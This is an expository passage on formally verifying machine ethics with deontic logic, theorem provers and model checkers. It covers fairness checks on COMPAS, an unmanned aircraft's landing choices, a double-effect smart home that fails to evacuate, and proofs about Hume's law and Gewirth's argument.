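In standard deontic logic, Isabelle took a few milliseconds to derive a contradiction from these rules. It also proved that someone ought to kill Mary, who appears in none of the rules. In system E, Isabelle's model finder found an interpretation in which all the rules and facts are true, which shows that they are consistent. It also found a counterexample to the claim that someone ought to kill Mary.

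Higher-order logic is undecidable, so these searches don't always succeed. One student tried a logic of time and action that needs infinitely many worlds, which Isabelle's model finders could not handle because they look only for finite models. Work on LogiKEy continues, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) applies it to teaching.

### Fairness in risk scores and loans

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) combine standard deontic logic with temporal logic. They define a system as fair if it makes decisions without considering sensitive attributes such as race or gender. Their axioms state that an ethical system is always fair, that an unfair system is biased, and that a biased system is unethical. From these axioms they prove that a system that ever stops being fair will violate ethics.

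This theorem mostly spells out what the axioms already imply, and some of the axioms are doubtful. One states that any system with an added tool for explaining its decisions is ethical. Since ethical systems are always fair, it follows that adding such a tool to a racist system would make it fair.

Priya and Rao then examined COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that predicted loan approvals. They used Z3, an automatic prover, to check five properties of each system against recorded decisions. COMPAS failed three and the loan system failed two, so they judged both unethical.

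Several of the formulas don't match their descriptions, however. The property that COMPAS must not label people as likely reoffenders because of their race has the form "it is not permitted that if a person is African-American, they get the label". In standard deontic logic, forbidding a statement means requiring its opposite. The opposite of this "if" statement is that the person is African-American and doesn't get the label, and the formula requires this of every defendant. Others have similar problems:

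| Property as described | What the formula requires | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS must not label people as likely reoffenders because of race | Every defendant is African-American and doesn't get the label | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS must not give the label to anyone without prior offences | Every defendant has no prior offences and doesn't get the label | Not satisfied |
| The loan system must not base decisions on gender | Every applicant is a woman and is refused | Not satisfied |
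| The loan system must give every applicant a decision | Every applicant is either approved or not approved | Satisfied |

Every system satisfies the last of these, even one that never answers anybody. Every system also satisfies the property that applicants who are refused a loan can appeal, because the encoding counts an appeal as available whenever the system has refused a loan.

Another property requires the loan system to treat applicants with similar incomes and credit scores alike. The formula matches this description, but almost any system with a cutoff would violate it. If the cutoff is a credit score of 700, applicants with 699 and 701 may be similar in every respect and still get different decisions. Priya T.V. and Rao attribute the failure to a gender disparity, although the formula doesn't mention gender.

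A better formula for race is easy to write. It requires the system's decision about each person to stay the same if only the person's recorded race changes. Priya and Rao define this property, known as counterfactual fairness, but it can't be tested from recorded decisions because they contain only one race for each person. An engineer with access to the system could run it again with the race changed, but the system might still use something closely linked to race, such as the person's address. Priya and Rao acknowledge that fairness has several competing definitions and that theirs covers only some of what people mean by it.

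### An aircraft taking off

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, used model checking on an unmanned aircraft that has to take off from an airport with between 3 and 40 obstacles. They labelled its actions obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft must not turn right at a certain point if an obstacle is there. An algorithm then removed the forbidden moves from the model, and they counted a path as ethical if it avoided every obstacle.

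The study's six model-checking queries include whether some path leads to take-off and whether the aircraft ever travels 250 metres. None contains an operator for obligation or permission, and none tests whether the aircraft avoids obstacles on every path. The published results are running times of about 41 to 116 milliseconds. They show that such checks can be fast, but the property involved is ordinary collision avoidance. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports that a follow-up study added changing surroundings and several agents.

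For a simple prohibition, leaving out the deontic operators does no harm. "The aircraft must never hit an obstacle" becomes "the aircraft never hits an obstacle", which a model checker can test. The operators become useful for working out what else the rules imply, or what a machine ought to do after breaking one. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) argues that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about obligations. Using a deontic logic that compares the results of an agent's available actions, the paper derives undesirable consequences from safety rules Intel had proposed for self-driving cars.

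### Choosing a logic

Expressing norms is not the main obstacle. Researchers have already written obligations in logic for aircraft, cars, courts and lenders. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does the same for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. A careful reviewer can find and correct mistakes like those in the COMPAS formulas.

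Choosing a logic is harder because different logics yield different conclusions from the same rules. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to stay open for quite some time, so they let users choose. Some logics can be ruled out because they lead to conclusions nobody would accept, such as that Mary must die, but other choices depend on moral views.

For example, suppose a robot ought to knock when it enters a ward, and it may enter at night. In system E, the conclusion that it ought to knock when it enters at night depends on whether the ranking of worlds is transitive, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Benzmüller and colleagues used Isabelle to confirm that the conclusion follows if the ranking is transitive.

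If the ranking of outcomes isn't transitive, a robot's duty to knock when it enters a ward may not hold at night. Suppose a hospital considers entering silently at night as good as knocking at night, and knocking at night as good as knocking by day, but entering silently at night worse than knocking by day. Then the robot ought to knock when it enters a ward, yet at night it may enter silently. Philosophers disagree about whether "better than" has to be transitive. Isabelle can prove what follows from either view, but the hospital has to choose one before anyone can prove that the robot does what it ought to do at night.

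## Machines proved to follow a given ethical code

Once a hospital has chosen and ranked its rules, proving that a robot follows them is ordinary verification. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied it to programs that make decisions for an unmanned aircraft, a small walking robot and a smart home. In each case people supplied the ethical code, and the researchers took it as given in the proof. All three systems did what their codes required, which in the smart home's case meant leaving people in a burning house.

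### Landing an aircraft that is low on fuel

An unmanned aircraft normally follows the Rules of the Air, which also bind human pilots. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) consider what the aircraft should do when no ordinary plan works. They prove that its program chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. These beliefs are entries in the program's database and may be wrong. An earlier paper by the same group, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the prototype and three scenarios, which came out of discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

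The program has an ethical policy, which is a list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them. In the basic policy, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. When the normal procedures fail, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it risks violating. The program compares plans by their worst violations first and considers milder ones only to break a tie. This is the same dictionary order used in the termination measure for Ackermann's function, applied to the number of violations at each rank.

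In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has to land. The prototype uses finer ranks here, with 5 as the worst:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

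The program chooses the road, which ties with the power lines at rank 4 but avoids the violation at rank 3. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a version with a fourth option, an empty field that violates nothing. They used a model checker to test every possible combination of available sites, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field, and on each worse site only if no better one is available.

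Dennis and colleagues use a model checker that runs the decision-making program itself, going back after each run to try a different input until it has covered them all. In the prototype, they used it on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming, and the planner offers three more plans. Turning left breaks only the right-turn rule. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft, the gravest violation in this scenario. An emergency landing carries the same risk, and also breaks the low-flying rule and may hit something on the ground. The program tries the left turn and, if that fails, returns to base.

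The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so it covered every order in which the plans could fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four formulas. Together, the formulas state that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. This is slightly weaker than a guarantee that the program chooses the best plan. A program that made the emergency landing before trying to return to base would also satisfy all four formulas, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of this kind can prove that the program always picks the best plan.

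### What the aircraft proof takes for granted

The program's choices depend almost entirely on the planner's labels. Dennis and colleagues wrote the prototype's planners by hand for each scenario, and the program cannot check that a road labelled "empty" is empty. They also assumed that the aircraft's normal behaviour was already ethical. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that testing or verification of the ordinary decision-making was supposed to guarantee this, and that the ethical policy was for exceptional circumstances.

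The labels record whether a plan violates a principle, but not how severe or how likely the violation is. Suppose one landing carries a slight risk of injuring one person and would also break a fence, while another would certainly hit a crowd. Each violates "do not harm people" once, so they tie on the highest-ranked principle, and the program would choose the landing that hits the crowd because it doesn't break the fence.

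The ranking can also be wrong without affecting the theorem. In the prototype's third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft crossing ahead. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as worst, at 4, and damaging the unmanned aircraft as mildest, at 1. The printed program reverses these numbers. This is probably a slip in the listing, because the paper reports that the aircraft turns left. But a program that used the printed ranks would drive into the manned aircraft, and the model checker would confirm that it had chosen the best plan under its policy.

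### A robot with Asimov's laws

A proof that a machine's choices follow its ethical code doesn't guarantee good outcomes. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models a robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two people who may walk towards it. The robot can stop a person by getting in the way. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its own destination, but could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot detects a person in danger and has a safe path to them, the robot never finds that this person has fallen in.

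Even that result depended on the layout. Whenever both people walked towards the hole at once in this model, the hole happened to block the robot's path to the second person. With a different layout, the robot might have had to abandon one person while it had a path to both. In an earlier experiment with real robots standing in for the people, the rescuer always succeeded when there was only one "human" to save. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

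In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues went on to verify part of a real robot's software. The ethical code they used for the test was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and famous, but don't recommend them as a code. Among other faults, the laws don't determine whom to save if two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

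The experiment used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One played the human and walked towards an object marked as dangerous. The other had an extra layer of software, a governor, which simulated each task the robot might carry out and chose among them. If the "human" was heading for danger, the governor also evaluated three points where the second robot could intercept the first.

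The governor compares tasks law by law, first by how close each task lets the human come to danger, then by how close it brings the robot to its ordered destination, and then by how close the robot itself comes to danger. If tasks are still tied, it picks the one with the shorter walk or the longer wait at the interception point. Distances beyond a threshold count as equal, so that a robot doesn't ignore an order just to move a safe human a little further from danger.

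In single demonstration runs, the robot avoided the dangerous object unless ordered to walk up to it, in which case it obeyed. When the "human" was also heading there, the robot blocked the "human's" path before obeying the order.

### Checking every comparison

For the proof, Bremner and colleagues translated the governor's decision rules from Python into a form the model checker could run. Instead of using the simulator, the model checker tried all three possible results for each law and each pair of tasks: one task is better, the other is better, or they are equal. With two tasks, the three laws give 27 combinations. With three tasks there are three pairs, which gives 27³, or 19,683, combinations before counting the tie-breaks.

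| Tasks | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | No circles | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The formulas state, for example, that if the robot chooses a task that puts it in more danger than another would, the other task is worse for the human or for obeying the order. Another formula, that the robot always chooses some task, quickly failed when the model checker tested it. The checker found cases in which the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, so there was no best task and the governor chose nothing. Real distances can't form such a cycle, so the team added the assumption that the comparisons are transitive and gave informal proofs of it. This made the search small enough to finish,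 and the robot always chose a task.

Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient because the governor generates three interception points. In the rescue experiments, however, the governor compared five tasks: those three points and the two objects in the arena. The exhaustive search therefore doesn't cover the choice the robot made in those experiments.

Induction could cover any number of tasks. A function that picks the best task from a list might look like this:

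```
best([t])      =  t
best(t :: ts)  =  t           if t is at least as good as best(ts)
                  best(ts)    otherwise
```

Assume that best(ts) is at least as good as every task in ts. If t is at least as good as best(ts), then by transitivity it is at least as good as all the others. If not, best(ts) is better than t and, by assumption, at least as good as the rest. ACL2 could prove this for lists of every length, as it does for sorting. An engineer would then have to write this part of the governor in ACL2, or show that the Python code does the same thing.

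The proof did not cover the simulator, which assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards an object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. The proof also never computes a distance, so it can't detect a reversed comparison. As printed, the first law's comparison ranks a task higher if it leaves the human closer to danger, though the robot's behaviour in the arena suggests that this is a misprint. If the error had been in the simulator's code, the experiments would have exposed it, but the model checker would not have.

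### Conflicting rules as first-order formulas

Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, use a theorem prover, which avoids the search through every state that a model checker makes. They consider systems of several programs, called agents, that act on shared information. Each moral rule limits the values that an agent may give to a variable. For example, a rule of caution might limit a car to 30 km/h on ice, while a rule of respect for other drivers might require at least 80 km/h on a motorway. An ethical rule, in their terms, ranks the moral rules, and the ranking may depend on the circumstances.

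No car can satisfy both rules on an icy motorway, so a prover can't show that it always does. Mermet and Simon therefore turn the ranked rules into new formulas that don't conflict. The agent must satisfy the higher rule whenever it applies, and the lower rule when only that one applies. If both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent must choose such a value. With caution ranked higher, the car has to stay at or below 30 km/h on the icy motorway and above 80 km/h on a dry one. These are ordinary first-order formulas, and the prover has to show that every action of the agent preserves them.

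Their main example is about lying. Agent C can't attend a meeting and has to give A and B a reason. It has a rule against hurting anyone and a rule against lying, and the rule against hurting ranks higher. There are four possible reasons. Mermet and Simon list two of them as hurtful to A, that C has a date with A's wife and that A is bad at organising meetings. They list one as hurtful to B, that C has crashed a car that B lent. They work out what C may tell A, and the same formulas determine what it may tell B:

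| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | C is ill, or C crashed B's car | Date with A's wife |
| C is ill | C is ill | C is ill |
| A organises meetings badly | C is ill, or C crashed B's car | A organises meetings badly |
| C crashed B's car | C crashed B's car | Any of the other three |

An agent that follows this code must tell B about the date with A's wife. If it has crashed B's car, it may tell B about an invented date with A's wife, while telling A about the crash. The code permits this because, under its rules, an answer can hurt only the person who hears it. Each rule looks reasonable, as does the ranking, and a proof that C obeys them would be valid.

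The method so far handles only rules that limit each variable separately, so it can't express a limit on speed that depends on how sharply the car is turning. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, in *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, apply the same approach to rules that express a system of moral values.

### Correct implementation and correct answers

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have proved into two kinds. Implementation properties establish that a program applies its ethical code correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the option that code ranks as least unethical. The proofs about Asimov's laws are of this kind. Scenario properties test the ethical code itself. Someone describes a situation in which they already know the right choice, and the model checker determines whether the machine always makes it. One example is the requirement that the aircraft choose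 an empty field over a road.

Dennis and Fisher compare this division to the one between verification and validation. A scenario property can be broad. For example, they tried to verify that a smart home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, whatever else is going on.

Another way to validate a code is to compare a machine's answers with an expert's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", in which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. Both methods need someone who knows the right answer, but people disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas.

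### The principle of double effect

Dennis and Fisher's smart home followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. The principle permits such an action only if its good effects outweigh the bad ones and the person intends only the good ones. It also forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill two people on the track. In one version, someone can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a person in front of it. Either action results in one death instead of two, but the principle permits the switch and forbids the push. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the two would survive even if that track were empty, whereas the push uses the person's body to stop the trolley.

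The smart home's program gives each action and consequence a number, called its utility, which is positive for good things and negative for bad ones. It permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The utility of the action itself is at least 0.
2. The utility of every intended consequence is at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a means to one with positive utility.
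5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

The program uses a "but-for" test to decide whether one thing is a means to another. It changes the first from true to false, lets everything else change accordingly, and checks whether the second becomes false too.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model has these rules, in slightly simplified form:

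```
the lights are on     if  the home turns them on
people can see        if  the lights are on or it is day
people leave          if  the home attempts an evacuation and people can see
people are safe       if  they leave or there is no danger
```

People being safe has utility +10. The lights being on has utility −1, because they use electricity. Everything else defaults to 0. The intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave, and the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that they are on.

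*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents a system in which a home must respond to a fire at night. The home should obviously turn on the lights and evacuate, which has a total utility of 10 − 1 = 9. But people couldn't see to reach safety without the lights, so the lights count as a bad means to a good end, and condition 4 forbids the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher write that they had missed this because they had not fully grasped the conditions. The paper's four authors couldn't agree on how to resolve the problem.

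The model as printed fails conditions 2 and 3 as well as condition 4. Condition 2 fails because the home intends the lights to be on, which has utility −1. Condition 3 fails because the home intends that people leave, which has utility 0, but not that they are safe, which has utility +10. Because condition 3 fails, the home couldn't evacuate by day either, when it doesn't need the lights. The original model was larger and may have had other utilities, but Dennis and Fisher discuss only one of the three faults in the published example.

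They are inclined to repair the model by treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then have utility 0, and the −1 would belong to something that doesn't help anyone escape. Here is how turning on the lights and evacuating at night fares, if the combined action intends whatever its two parts intend:

| Condition | Published model | After the repair |
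|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad | Met (0) | Met (0) |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Not met (lights, −1) | Met (lights, 0) |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Not met (highest is 0) | Not met (highest is 0) |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Not met (lights lead to safety) | Met |
| 5. The total is positive | Met (9) | Met (9) |

The repair is therefore not enough, because the model also has to include people's safety among the things the home intends. Even then, the outcome depends on which version of condition 2 applies. Dennis and Fisher describe it in words as "greater than or equal to zero", but their formula requires every intended consequence to have a utility above 0. Under the formula, the home still couldn't evacuate, because it also intends that the lights are on and that people leave, and both have utility 0.

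### When a harm counts as a means

The repair also has the awkward consequence that condition 4 could permit the push in the trolley case. The pushed person's body stops the trolley, and the death plays no part in stopping it. A modeller could therefore give the collision utility 0 and treat the death as a further consequence, as the repair treats the electricity. The death would then not be a means to anything. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the collision and the death seem too closely connected for anyone to intend one without the other.

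Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, instead call an effect a means if removing the people and things involved in it would prevent the good effect. Switching the trolley would still save the two people on the main track if nobody were on the side track, so the death there is a side effect. When someone is pushed in front of the trolley, that death is a means, however the modeller describes the collision, because the trolley would not stop without the person.

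But if the bad effect in the smart home is that the lights use electricity, this test removes the lights, and then nobody can see to leave. The home would again be unable to evacuate, even after the repair. The "but-for" test can give the right answer for the home and the wrong one for the push, while the removal test does the reverse.

A simpler explanation is that a penny's worth of electricity is not the kind of harm the principle is about. One could count it in the total but ignore it in the conditions about intentions and means. However, the utilities alone don't show which harms to ignore, since the lights have utility −1 in the smart home and so does a death in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley cases. Conditions 2 and 4 depend only on whether a utility is negative, so they apply equally to both.

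### Proving verdicts about intentions

Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that computation is part of reasoning, has applied that view to ethics with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, extends a first-order theory of events with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

Statements about knowledge need such operators because replacing equals by equals inside them can make a true statement false. A detective may know that the killer is the owner of the knife without knowing that Moe is the killer, even if Moe owns the knife. If "knows" were an ordinary first-order predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. ACL2 replaces equals by equals all the time, so an ACL2 user would have to store what the detective knows as text and reason about the text.

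In the trolley cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the prover an axiom stating that the agent ought to save the two people on the track. Because the agent knows its situation and believes it has this obligation, a rule of the logic yields that it intends to save them. An action passes if it is not forbidden, its net benefit exceeds a threshold, the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. Throwing the switch passes, while pushing a person onto the track fails only the last condition. The prover took 0.49 seconds to settle that condition for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push, plus about a second to simulate the events in each case.

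Unlike the aircraft's policy, this code can permit an action by one machine and forbid the same action by another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the principle. A verifier therefore needs access to a machine's intentions, which it can't infer from behaviour or utilities alone. They conclude that a complete black box would be impossible to verify, because the verifier would have to trust the machine's own reports.

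The condition about bad intentions has a further weakness. It requires that the prover can't derive from the axioms that the agent intends harm. A verifier who knows little about an agent will have few axioms about its intentions, so the agent can pass because of the verifier's ignorance. And because first-order logic is undecidable, in practice the verifier has to stop the search at some point and assume that there is no proof.

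The formalisation leaves out a condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider important, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Including it would require reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which is harder to automate. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler report that researchers have also used the logic for virtue ethics and for akrasia, acting against one's better judgement. In one demonstration, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to retaliate against an attack.

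### Approving rules without seeing their consequences

Some researchers think explicit rules solve the problem of validation, because the people affected by a machine can read and approve its rules and rankings, which would make it "correct by construction". Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample. Most people would agree that a home shouldn't do bad things as a means to good ones, and that leaving the lights on has a small cost. Few would notice that the two together prevent an evacuation at night, and the specialists in machine ethics who built the system didn't notice it either.

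A theorem prover or model checker can help by deriving what the rules imply before anyone approves them. In the smart home example, the scenario property about fires fails immediately, and the counterexample is a house on fire at night. In the meeting example, a table of permitted answers would probably have been enough to alert a reader to the problem with A's wife.

Checking scenario properties reveals only the faults that someone thinks to look for, but some checks don't require anyone to imagine a particular disaster. For example, a model checker can test whether the code always permits at least one option. In the published smart-home model, the code permits none on the night of the fire. Condition 5 requires a total utility above 0, but turning on the lights alone has a total of −1. Doing nothing and attempting an evacuation in the dark, which achieves nothing, both have a total of 0.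 A model checker could have found this fault without any information about what a home should do in a fire, much as it found the circular comparisons that left the robot with no task.

Approving an ethical code is harder still if the code changes afterwards. Dennis and Fisher expect some future machines to learn their users' values over time and store them as explicit rules. They suggest that such a machine could rerun a set of standard scenarios after each change and raise an alarm if the new rules give an unacceptable answer. Drechsler and Plump likewise propose verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development. Both proposals require someone to decide in advance which answers are unacceptable.

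## Whether a moral principle can itself be proved

Nobody needed a proof to see that the smart home should have evacuated people from a fire, but the facts about the fire alone would not prove it. They imply that people who stay will die, but not that the home ought to get them out. The proof also needs a moral premise, which is a statement about what someone ought, may or must not do. "One ought to save lives when doing so takes little sacrifice" would be enough here. A sceptic could ask for a proof of this premise too, and that proof would need premises of its own.

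### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, for instance about God or human affairs, and then switch without explanation to what ought to be the case. He asked how an "ought" could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophers now call the claim that no such deduction is possible Hume's law.

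Collecting more facts doesn't help prove a moral principle. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's law to AI systems that learn from human choices, such as which of two answers people prefer. Data about what people chose don't show what they ought to have chosen. If nurses usually attend to the loudest patients first, a robot could learn to do the same from the hospital's records, but the records would not show whether it should. An engineer could instead assume a moral theory and use the data only to set its numbers, such as how much weight to give to pain. But then, as *The Specification Trap* points out, the theory is the moral premise, and it did not come from the data.

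### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's law is false as people usually state it. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book by the logician Gillian Russell, presents his argument as a dilemma. Let p be "tea-drinking is common in England" and let Oq be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Both of these arguments are valid:

```
Argument 1:   p                   therefore   p or Oq
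Argument 2:   p or Oq,   not p    therefore   Oq
```

Hume's law fails whether or not "p or Oq" is a moral statement. If it is, argument 1 derives a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, argument 2 derives a moral conclusion from two premises that aren't moral.

As in Ross's paradox about the letter, Prior adds "or" and an arbitrary statement to something true. Nobody thinks this shows how we ought to treat New Zealanders, so logicians have looked for a version of Hume's law that Prior's examples don't refute.

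### Proving a version of Hume's law

In 1989 Pigden published a proof that non-moral premises can't entail a substantive moral conclusion. It is based on the idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. For example, argument 1 stays valid if "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Pigden proved that if a term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, the argument stays valid when that term is replaced with any other of the same grammatical type. The theorem makes an exception for logical words such as "not", so Pigden has to deny that "ought" is a logical word, and therefore that deontic logic is really logic.

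Gerhard Schurz's 1997 theorem allows "ought" to be a logical word. If purely factual premises imply a conclusion containing "ought", one can replace whatever ought to happen with anything else and the argument stays valid. In argument 1, for example, one could replace what ought to happen to the New Zealanders with praise. The theorem covers many deontic logics, but not those with bridge principles, which are axioms that link "is" and "ought". Applying it also requires a list of the normative words in advance, and people who disagree about Hume's law often disagree about that list.

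In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) also classify sentences by form. They call a sentence purely descriptive if it doesn't contain O, and purely normative if it consists only of O-statements joined by words like "and" and "not". For four deontic logics, including the standard one, they prove that consistent, purely descriptive premises never imply a purely normative conclusion unless the conclusion is a theorem of logic. Their result doesn't apply to "p or Oq", which is neither purely descriptive nor purely normative.

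In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell defines normative sentences using the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic rather than a list of words. A sentence is normative under this definition if changing only which worlds are ideal can turn it from true to false.

Suppose patient A arrives first but patient B is sicker. The robot serves A first in world 1 and B first in world 2. It ought to serve B first if only world 2 is ideal, and A first if only world 1 is ideal. "B is sicker than A" is true in both worlds whichever is ideal, so it is descriptive and doesn't imply that the robot ought to serve B first.

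By this definition, "p or Oq" is normative because, if p is false, its truth depends on which worlds are ideal. Argument 2 therefore has a normative premise and is not a counterexample to Hume's law. Argument 1 does go from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises never imply a normative conclusion unless, given those premises, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal. Argument 1 falls under this exception, because if p is true, "p or Oq" is true whichever worlds are ideal.

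Other exceptions come from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a robot can't reach two patients at once, it follows that the robot isn't obliged to. The premise is a fact about the building, but no choice of ideal worlds could make the conclusion false, because the robot doesn't reach both patients in any world. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, raised a similar case against an earlier version of the theorem, using the principle that whatever is necessary is also obligatory, which produces an "ought" that nobody could violate.

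The exception covers every case in which descriptive premises imply a normative conclusion, so the theorem can't be used to test whether a doubtful argument is valid. But it does show that any "ought" that follows from facts alone is true under every moral standard the logic can represent. Such an "ought" can't help a hospital choose between treating the sickest first and treating patients in order of arrival.

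Pigden points out that Hume's law is compatible with moral statements being true or false, though it is sometimes taken to show that they are neither. Russell proves similar theorems about other topics, with similar exceptions. For example, statements about the past don't imply statements about the future, but nobody concludes from this that statements about the future can't be true.

### Gewirth's argument

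The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find premises that nobody who acts at all could reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* describes the argument of his book *Reason and Morality* (1978), in which each agent reasons as follows:

1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
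4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards. A burglar regards breaking into a house as good in this sense. Well-being includes life, health and whatever else people generally need to act successfully.

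Gewirth's conclusion, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires everyone to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. He believed that he had escaped Hume's law because he started from value judgements that agents have to make, not from facts about them. If his argument works, it shows that any agent who denies the principle contradicts themselves, but not that all agents actually have rights to freedom and well-being.

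### The proof in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They used Carmo and Jones's deontic logic and added a logic of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. They aimed to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth.

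The proof needs several premises that Gewirth had not stated. In simplified form, the axioms are:

| Axiom | Origin |
|---|---|
| If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them | Added |
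| Whoever is an agent is an agent from every point of view | Added |
| If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for someone | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to Gewirth's text |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it isn't possible | Added |

Let W be "I have freedom and well-being". The first three axioms lead to the conclusion that W is necessarily good for me. The rest of the proof is then short:

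```
It ought to be that W                            necessary goods ought to be so
It ought to be that W is possible                what ought to be so ought to be possible
It ought to be that nobody interferes with W     interference
I have a right to W                              definition of a right
```

Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Its model finder also found an interpretation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms are true, so the axioms are consistent.

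*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018), the original version, showed only that each agent must claim the right for themselves. In 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof that each agent must also grant it to every other agent. According to the comments in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the file that contains both proofs, the step from claiming the right for oneself to granting it to everyone uses only logic and no universal moral principle.

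The axiom about necessary goods makes this step easy, however. It applies to everyone's necessary goods from everyone's point of view, and its "ought" isn't relative to any particular person. If Brenda's freedom is necessarily good for Brenda, then Albert must also accept that she ought to have it. The axiom also links "good for someone" to "ought", so the proof is no exception to Hume's law.

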